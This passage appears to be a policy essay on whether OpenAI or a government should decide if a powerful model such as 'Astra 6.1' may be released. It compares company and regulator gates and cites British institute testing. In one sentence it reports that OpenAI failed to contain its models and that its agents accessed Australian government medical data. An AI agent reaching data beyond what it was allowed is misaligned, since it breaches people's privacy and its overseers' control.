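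AI companies can refuse a request from the White House, but they may comply because they want government contracts and favourable rules. The public may never learn what officials asked for. Federal officials who ask OpenAI for a delay are formally advisers, like the members of Axon's ethics board, though they have far more influence.

### Whether a company should decide alone

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for cancelling the model but argues that no private company should have the final say on whether such a model is safe enough to release. Companies have strong financial reasons to offer the best model available. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its own models, and it had taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Even if OpenAI keeps making careful decisions, its rivals may use any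 delay to overtake it. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

The point about rivals is the most convincing, because even a perfect gate at OpenAI would not stop another developer from releasing a dangerous model. It also fits Anthropic's reason for giving up its promise to pause. A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of stopping, at least among companies the government could regulate.

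Governments already stop companies from selling medicines and aircraft that those companies made. The weakest form of the reply to Jackson's article is therefore a reader's comment that only OpenAI could decide not to release the model, because OpenAI had made it.

There are better reasons to leave the decision with the developer. Its staff know the model best and can act quickly. OpenAI reached a conclusion about Astra one night and announced new restrictions the next day. A government office might take months, which would keep a useful model from people trying to find and fix security flaws before attackers use them. Officials also have political interests. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr after a change of leadership, and a future administration could hold back a model because it disliked the company, or approve a dangerous one to stay ahead of China. Developers might also be less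 careful if they had official approval, because they could blame the government if something went wrong.

Most of these are reasons to keep the company's gate, but they don't count against adding a second. A drug company can abandon a drug at any time, but it cannot sell one without a regulator's approval. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could still have cancelled GPT-6.1, and an agency could also have refused GPT-6 or GPT-6.2. The objections about speed and politics remain, and they are stronger for software that companies update every few weeks than for drugs that take years to test. A legislature could reduce these problems by reviewing only models above a capability threshold, setting a deadline for the agency and letting companies appeal to a court. The agency would need skilled staff and access to models before release. The British institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that a government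 can assemble such a team, but the institute published its results after OpenAI had released the model.
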